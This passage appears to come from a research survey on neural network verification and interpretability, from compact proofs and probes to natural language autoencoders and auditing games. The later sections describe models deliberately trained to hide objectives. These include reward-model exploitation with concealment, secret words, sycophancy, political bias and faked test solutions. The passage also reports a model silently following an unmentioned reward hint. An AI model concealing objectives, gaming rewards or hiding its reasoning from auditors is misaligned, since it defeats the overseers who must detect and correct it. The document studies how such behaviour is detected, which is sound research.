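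A verifier can also divide the region and check each part. Splitting [0.4, 0.6] at 0.5 gives the range [−0.1, 0.1] for $y$ in each half, which proves that $y$ never exceeds 0.1. But halving the range of each of ten inputs produces 1,024 parts, and a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Verifiers often split on whether individual units are on or off instead, but each split can still double the work. Deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete for networks made of such units, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

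### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their tools every year in a competition that gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

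That success rate depends on which tasks the organisers and entrants chose to include. A classic set of tasks uses networks with about 13,000 weights that turn five numbers about two aircraft into advice for avoiding a collision. Several image classifiers have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million, but some of its tasks alter only a single pixel. The two vision transformers, which use the same general design as language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their designers cut them to two and three layers to make verification easier, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

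Proofs are also hard to obtain for networks trained specially to make proofs easier. One such network classified 83.5% of 10,000 small pictures correctly. The verifier proved that 66.0% of the pictures would still be classified correctly under changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, and it reached its 1,000-second limit on 6.6%. A wider version of the network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 60.3% of the pictures and ran out of time on 14.3%. When researchers trained the original design to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, it classified only 57.2% of unaltered pictures correctly.

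These methods are still far from working on large language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the main proof techniques so far work only on small networks, though it expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of weights. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead seeks a rigorous bound on how often a model behaves unsafely. It notes that earlier estimates of rare behaviour had no guarantee of accuracy.

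A proof also depends on the program that produces it. In the 2026 competition, one new tool produced 955 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The established tool NeuralSAT produced 94 such results, the winner produced one, and the tool in second place, Vibecheck, produced none. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant that is itself based on an opaque model. A tool that makes no errors in a competition could still make them on other problems. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

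Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can change with the software that runs the network.

### Compact proofs

Local robustness concerns only the inputs close to a given one. The obvious way to prove how accurate a model is on all its inputs is to run it on every one, which is possible only for tiny problems. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation of how a model works could shorten the proof.

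They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy across all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They studied the weights and found that a model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the most-attended numbers to its output. A description like this of the computation inside a network is called a mechanistic explanation.

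The proof uses parts of this explanation to reduce the number of cases. For example, in the input 12, 40, 63, 7, the largest number is 63 and the last is 7. Because of how these models combine information, if a model is right on every arrangement ending in 7 that uses only 63, 7 and 12, and on every arrangement ending in 7 that uses only 63, 7 and 40, it must also be right on the original input. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Other shortcuts replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and allow for the worst-case effect of whatever the approximations leave out.

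| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the fuller explanation to avoid those checks too | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guaranteed accuracy falls even though the model stays the same. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the model. They measured what a proof left unexplained by counting the numbers someone would still need to look up to describe the model's behaviour. Running every input left about a billion such numbers, while the proof guaranteeing 95.3% accuracy left about 16,000. Better understanding also improved the guarantee at a given proof length. Without a refinement based on knowing which parts of the model barely vary, the 70.2% guarantee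 fell to 34.9%.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. A short proof with a high guarantee is strong evidence that the explanation is right. A low guarantee is harder to interpret, because a proof must cover the worst possible combination of all the small unexplained parts. In one case, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

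Later work has extended the method to other small models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proves how one common type of layer contributes to a simple arithmetic task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proves bounds close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of its models, which combine operations such as reorderings of five objects.

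Researchers wrote these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how they could in principle derive one from a crosscoder, a second network that describes a model's activations at many layers using one set of learned features. On a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gave meaningful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model.

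The most complete proof would be to run the model on every possible input, which requires no understanding of how the model works. This would establish that the model is competent without explaining its answers, much as a perfect exam record would establish the competence of a doctor who could not explain a diagnosis.

### The specification problem

A proof needs a formal statement of correct behaviour, called a specification. Gross and colleagues could prove a claim about accuracy because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition. People often turn to machine learning because they cannot write a specification. For example, nobody has an exact definition of a male retina.

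Local robustness avoids the problem by taking the correct answer for one photograph as given. The proof is then only as reliable as that answer, which was in dispute for the participant whose recorded sex and genetic sex differed. The proof also does not show that the network reaches its answer for a sound reason. Changing the brightness by one or two levels would not remove the lettering from a chest X-ray, so a verifier could prove that a network was robust even if it relied on the letters. The proof also does not cover larger changes, such as a different camera or a group of sicker patients.

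Some specifications depend on another learned model. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition concerns a network that generates images of road scenes with a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula gives the distance to a vehicle in an image, so a second network estimates it, and the verifier proves that the estimate is close to the requested distance. If the second network's estimates are wrong, the proof can succeed even when the image shows the vehicle at the wrong distance.

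Language raises the same difficulty. Another set of tasks is meant to show that a classifier will recognise a question, such as whether the user is talking to a robot, however the user phrases it. The designers generated rewordings, used a language model to turn each into a list of numbers, and drew a box around the results. Verifiers then tried to prove that a small network with about 4,000 weights classifies every point in the box correctly. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

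Full specifications exist mainly where people already had rules. A power grid must balance the electricity flowing in and out at each connection, so engineers can state exactly what a neural network's plan for the grid must satisfy. Go also has exact rules, but proving that KataGo beats every opponent from a given position would require checking a vast number of continuations. Partial specifications are easier to write. Collins Aerospace asks verifiers to show that a network's estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life moves in the expected direction when sensor readings change. Such a proof can rule out some absurd answers but does not show that the estimate is accurate.

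Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" propose specifying what a system must not do, which can be much simpler than specifying everything it should do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, defines the approach by three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

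This framework partly addresses the specification problem. The world model can leave out anything irrelevant to the safety specification and should, where feasible, be conservative about the rest. The definition also allows several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, so people who are unsure what to require need not settle on a single rule. For a program that sets drug doses, a hospital could specify a maximum concentration in the blood and use a model of how the body clears the drug, without having to define the ideal dose for every patient.

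The guarantee would then depend on whether the model of drug clearance was right for the hospital's patients, and someone would have to test that. The approach also helps most when people can describe the harm without solving the original task. For example, a laboratory can measure whether a drug has reached a dangerous concentration. But the main harm from a program that diagnoses disease from photographs is a missed disease, and a formal specification that ruled it out would have to state which photographs show the disease.

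## Reading knowledge from a model's internal activity

Nobody can state exactly which photographs show eye disease, but a network that detects it well must compute something that separates diseased eyes from healthy ones. Someone with white-box access can look for that something in the activations. Asking a language model to explain itself is cheaper and needs no such access. All of these approaches can produce a convincing account that is wrong, so each needs a check that does not rely on the account itself:

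| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | A request for reasons | The model's stated reasons | Change a suspected cause in the prompt and see whether the answer changes |
| Linear probe | Activations, with labels from people | A score for one property | Control tasks, and altering the activations |
| Contrast-consistent search | Activations for pairs of opposite statements, without labels | A probability that each statement is true | Questions with known answers |
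| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | A few active features, which people then label | Alter a feature and watch the output |
| Attribution graph | One prompt | A diagram of which features influenced which | Alter the same features in the original model |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A few short passages of English | Alter the activation, use other tools, or search the training data |

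In language model research, "an activation" means the whole list of numbers that the network holds at one layer for one word or piece of a word.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it writes beforehand. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, review experiments that tested this. When researchers cut the written reasoning short or inserted errors into it, the final answer often stayed the same. When they put a misleading hint in the prompt, models sometimes acted on it without mentioning it in their reasoning.

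*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) includes a small experiment that shows how a comparison can expose a cause the model doesn't mention. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It always gave one until they added a line of code to its instructions that assigned a reward to even numbers. Then it almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The effect changed with small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model, so the experiment shows that such omissions happen but not how often.

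This kind of check needs only black-box access, but the tester has to suspect the right cause first. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Many participants did not notice and explained why they had picked a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell these explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice.

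### Probes

A linear probe is about the simplest way to read an activation directly. It takes the list of numbers $h$ and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose an auditor has the retinal model's activations for several thousand photographs and knows which participants smoke. The auditor adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for smokers and low for everyone else, then tries the probe on new photographs. If it does well, the activations carry information about smoking.

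The retinal model may still not use that information. In an activation with only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, the rest of the network might use $h_1$ and ignore $h_2$. If $h_2$ tracks smoking, a probe could read smoking from it perfectly, but changing $h_2$ would never change the model's answer. To test whether the model uses smoking, an auditor therefore has to change the activation in the direction the probe found and see whether the prediction of sex changes.

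A second worry is that the probe may have learned the task by itself, using the activations only to tell one input from another. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. For a probe that reads a word's part of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels has a selectivity of 27 points. If it scored 95% on the random labels, its 97% would be little evidence that the language model represents parts of speech.

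A control task does not help when the labels are unreliable. The auditor can find out who smokes, but people cannot label some of the most useful knowledge a model might hold.

### The vault and the diamond

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what will happen after each possible action, including what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video to decide whether the diamond is safe. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predicted video would still appear to show the diamond, even though the system's activations might contain the information that it was gone.

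The obvious solution is to train a second network, the reporter, to read those activations and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People label as many cases as they can, and training rewards the reporter for matching the labels. At least two reporters would match them:

- A direct translator finds the system's own information about the diamond and reports it.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

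The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever people can judge correctly. They differ when the thief fools the camera, but people would mislabel that case, so including it in the training data would favour the simulator. Collecting more labels of the same kind cannot fix this. Imitating a person might also be easier for a network to learn than translating the system's knowledge from whatever form it takes.

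A medical reporter could fail in the same way. If a network detects a disease at a stage that doctors miss, a reporter trained on doctors' diagnoses might learn to report what a doctor would conclude. Its answers would look accurate on every case the doctors had labelled, but it would fail to report the disease in the cases that doctors miss, which are the reason to use the network.

### Contrast-consistent search

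Collin Burns and colleagues tried in 2022 to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. They made two versions of each yes-or-no question, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and recorded the model's activation for each. They then adjusted the activations so that both groups had the same average, which stopped a probe from simply detecting the last word.

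Let $p^+$ be the probe's output for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ its output for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is smallest when the two outputs add up to 1. The probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term is added, which is smaller when one output is close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

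That result shows that a probe can recover correct answers without training on labels, but not that the probe found the model's knowledge. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that properties other than truth can also minimize the loss. For example, if half the questions contain the word "banana" and the other half contain "shed", a probe can output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for every banana question and the reverse for every shed question. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is zero, although the probe has learned nothing about the answers. The same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the question.

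Farquhar and colleagues also trained probes on real models after adding distracting words or a character's opinion to the text. The probes often detected the distraction instead of the answer. The opinion is more worrying because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. In the vault example, a watcher who believes the diamond is there also rejects the statement that it is gone, so a human simulator would pass the consistency test.

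### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A probe looks for a property that someone has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks an activation into parts and leaves people to work out afterwards what the parts mean. It first turns the activation into a long list of feature strengths $f_i$, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{h} = c + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots + f_md_m$$

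where each $d_i$ is a fixed list of numbers and $c$ is a constant. Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ while penalising the use of many features at once. Researchers do this because a single unit in a language model usually takes part in representing many unrelated things, whereas a feature often corresponds to something a person can name.

A person or another model names the feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. If those texts are all about Texas, they label it "Texas". One can test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a label can pass this test by describing something that only correlates with what the feature does. A feature that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso might represent Texas or large cities in the southern United States.

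Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested such labels by changing the features. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised the whole sentence. To find out which, the team built a replacement model, which imitates the original but does part of its computation with 30 million features of the kind a sparse autoencoder finds. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the features influenced one another and the answer. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

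The graph was still a hypothesis about Claude because it described the replacement model, so the team tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt was still about Dallas.

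A label only describes when a feature is active, whereas the swap tests what the feature does. Licensing boards have no comparable way to test a doctor. The swap could easily have failed. If the "Texas" feature had only accompanied the computation, Claude would probably have kept answering "Austin". The team also chose the labels before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

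The evidence is more limited than the example may suggest. Some internal effects of an intervention are bound to match the graph because the experiment holds earlier layers fixed, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Even in those cases, the graph captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

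### Natural language autoencoders

Reading thousands of features takes time and training. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of features with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, build one from two copies of the model under study:

1. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a prompt would normally have a word, along with an instruction to describe it. It writes four or five short passages.
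2. The activation reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation.

If $h$ is the activation and $z$ the description, training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim AV(h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its errors. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: for the open models in the study, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that gave the best reconstructions. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

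$$FVE = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require $z$ to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the team first trains both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model might be "thinking about" at that point. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries. The descriptions therefore look like plausible accounts of a model's thoughts partly because the verbalizer was first trained on Claude's guesses.

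The verbalizer's descriptions also contain invented claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. False claims remained common throughout training, though they usually fitted the theme of the text. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and treat them as hypotheses to test by other means.

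In one of their tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. Claude stopped ending the next line with "rabbit", and about half the time ended it with "mouse" or "house". In the odd-number experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. Claude then gave more odd numbers than after a random change to its activation. The second result is stronger because the edit contained no odd numbers for Claude to repeat.

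Another test used evidence from outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to Russian well before the answer began. This suggested a fault in the training data, and the team found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

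### Whether a description that fits is true

Šekrst and Geld accept these tests but object to treating a good reconstruction as evidence that a description is true. In their example, a description lists the apologetic words that the activation goes with and also claims that the model is choosing a gentler way to break bad news. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, someone could delete the claim about the model's choice, or replace it with a false one whose wording doesn't make the reconstruction less accurate, without lowering the score.

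Later experiments support the objection. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one claim at a time in descriptions from a published NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter. Still, the descriptions scored well mainly by conveying the gist. In small artificial settings where Dingeto knew every fact, the two networks also developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstructor find the right activation.

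*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used another published NLA to compare descriptions. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor matched an activation to its own description rather than to a description of a different conversation. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim added, it matched the activation to the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The reconstructor stood in for a human reader, with the advantage of access to the real activation. The false claims were also only about the content of the conversation, which anyone can check. Denamganaï notes that labelling claims about the model's own processing as true or false would require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

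More training does not necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on the open model Qwen3-8B and tested them on questions with known answers, such as the period a book passage comes from. Performance on that question improved early in training and then declined, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Still, for almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B dated the passages more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the passages themselves. The same was true when it judged a blogger's age or an essay writer's native language. A model's failure to state something when asked is therefore poor evidence that its activations lack it.

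Researchers can reward accuracy directly, at least for claims they can check against the text. Bazzani and Mossing did this in a short final stage of training, which substantially raised the share of accurate claims. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because a vague claim is harder to mark as false. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reconstruct the source text from an activation and have a separate model answer questions about it, so a reader can inspect the reconstructed text. Dingeto instead trains the model under study to keep chosen facts easy for a probe to read, then compares each description with the probe. On a model with 160 million weights, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. This works only for facts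 chosen in advance, while much of the appeal of NLAs is that their descriptions can include things nobody thought to ask about.

None of these remedies works for claims about why a model did something. For those claims, Šekrst and Geld want descriptions to identify an activation separately from explaining its role, and to mark the explanation as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. They also argue that there are no independent checks for the behaviour auditors most want to catch, such as a hidden objective, because nobody knows the true answer. This slightly overstates the problem, because their own proposed test doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. Editing the explanation and using the difference to steer the model, as in the rhyme experiment, can show whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

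The results of such a test can still be interpreted in different ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after they made the evaluations more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation would behave the same way if it represented that the prompt looked artificial. Fraser-Taliente's team also derived a direction by comparing a prompt about being tested with a matched prompt, and mentions of testing rose when they added it to the activations. This makes Šekrst and Geld's explanation less likely, but it does not establish that the model believed it was being tested. The team uses the measure to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

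The absence of a claim from a description is even weaker evidence. In one safety evaluation, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions mentioned testing less often than Claude's text. The team sampled only 50 positions from responses thousands of words long, but even descriptions taken right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other tools can detect it in the activations.

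## Experiments on whether internal inspection works

When researchers inspect an ordinary language model and find no hidden objective, they cannot tell whether the model has none or they missed it. To remove this doubt, they train a model organism, a model in which they have deliberately planted a hidden property, and give it to investigators who do not know what the property is. Some investigators can only chat with the model, while others can also read its activations or search its training data. Comparing how often each group finds the property shows how much each kind of access helps.

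Researchers cannot test medical licensing this way, because they cannot train a doctor to have a hidden fault and then check whether the licensing board finds it. The nearest equivalent is Public Citizen's partial list of doctors whose practice hospitals had restricted.

### The 2025 auditing game

Developers train language models partly with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models even where the scoring was faulty. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

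*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This is weaker evidence for internal tools than it appears, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that earlier successes with this model relied crucially on access to its training data. When they let AI agents search the text from the first stage of training, the agents often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost at once.

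Even the internal tools could depend on that text. Bricken and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents because human teams cannot play again once they know the answer. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one trained without the Oxford documents. The first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a way to search for the incriminating text.

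Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic text only. They gave it to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no information about the 2025 game. To win, the agent had to establish that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Agents with the NLA and a chat window sometimes won without any training data. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not why the model added it.

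*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026), a commentary on the work, puts the win rate at 12 to 15%, four to five times that of the baselines. At that rate, the agents with the NLA would still have failed in about six runs out of seven. The team also had an advantage that a real auditor would lack, because it trained the NLA at a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Output from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward models behind them.

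### Planted secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted facts in models instead of motives. Some models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Others followed instructions hidden in an encoded string. A third group gave advice that suited a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess each secret.

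Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue, was among the most effective techniques. With this or a variant in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows the words that a middle layer would predict next, also helped on these tasks, but less. A model can refuse a question without using its secret, so activations recorded during a refusal often do not contain it. No technique worked well when the auditor asked directly for the secret word, though prefilling did better when the prompt asked for the word in another language.

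As a control, the team took the same readings from the original models, before they had learned any secret. These readings helped the auditor only with the encoded instructions, which the original models could already partly decode. The useful signal therefore came mostly from the planted secrets.

The choice of training data mattered as much as the choice of tool. For an earlier draft, the team trained the secret-word models without any unrelated conversations, which biased the models' activations towards the secret and made internal tools look unrealistically effective. For the final version, the team added ten times as many unrelated examples.

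Another doubt is that a tool which describes activations in words might simply be guessing the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports giving the same text to three models that had each learned a different secret word. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) made for the original model, applied unchanged, gave a different answer for each. Guessing the text could not have produced that difference, because all three models read the same text.

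### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour, teaching it through either example conversations or documents describing it, and then giving the model either milder or stronger training not to admit to it.

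The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end of each run, it named ten behaviours the model might have, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. This raised success to 58.0% with plain-text openings and 51.6% with openings that were the start of a reply. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than chat.

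White-box tools helped only on some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and then received the milder training, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. One tool altered the activations to make the model more honest, and success fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

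Sparse autoencoders had one clear success. The agent recognised a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But it recognised the same bias in 15 of 16 runs when it used prefilling with the helper model. On a model that faked solutions to programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competitions, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". Some of the poor results may therefore reflect the agent's limited ability, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same output.

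### Pando and the elicitation confounder

If prompting alone can bring out a planted property, success with an internal tool does not prove that the tool read anything useful, because the investigator might have learned as much by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and reports an experiment designed to control for it.

Researchers fine-tuned (trained further) 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to answer yes or no according to randomly chosen rules. Each question listed ten facts, such as a car's brand, price and condition. Each rule was a decision tree, a series of if-then tests, that used one to four of these facts. A third of the models learned to give only the answer, a third to add the true reason, and a third to add a false reason that cited only facts the rule did not use. In one scenario, a model judged whether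 a request broke a policy. If its rule depended on low oversight, missing logs and high risk, its false reason might cite the user's trust score.

An agent then saw ten questions with the model's answers, plus at most one kind of help. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other questions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

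| Help besides the ten answers | Model gives no reason | Model gives true reason | Model gives false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prompting the model for its reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
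| Computer search for rules that fit, without a language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradient attribution calculates how strongly a small change in each part of the question would shift the model's answer between yes and no. Relevance patching is a refined version of it. When the model gave true reasons, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. When it did not, the gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing with attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit.

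The last row weakens even the gradient result. The computer search had no access to the model's internals. It looked for decision trees that fitted the ten answers and took a majority vote among them, with the advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree. It achieved nearly half the improvement of relevance patching for models that gave no reason, and nearly all of it for models that gave false reasons. Some of the gain from internal access may therefore have made up for GPT-5.1's imperfect use of the ten answers.

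Relevance patching was clearly better at showing which facts mattered. Without reasons from the model, it raised the agent's score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. But the agent also had to work out where each cut-off lay, which is harder. On rules that used four facts, no method predicted more than 61% of answers correctly.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. In one scenario, whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, which depended mostly on which fact was being scored. So the logit lens could show that the model was processing a car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision.

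The paper gives a mathematical limit on what internal access can add. Let $D$ be the observed answers, $V$ the model's explanation, $X$ a new question, $Y$ the model's answer to it and $W$ the output of an internal tool. For an ideal predictor,

$$\text{gain in accuracy from } W \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ carries about the answer beyond what the other three already provide. If a true explanation already settles the answer, $I$ is zero and no internal tool can help. The limit is loose in other cases. A hundredth of a bit of extra information, where a yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, already permits a gain of almost 6 points. It also applies only to an ideal predictor, and a real agent can benefit from a tool that merely makes the existing information easier to use.

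Pando did not test NLAs, but later work suggests they have similar trouble with decisions. Bazzani and Mossing gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and used NLA descriptions to judge whether the hint had caused its wrong answers. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-reading tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

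### From planted properties to natural ones

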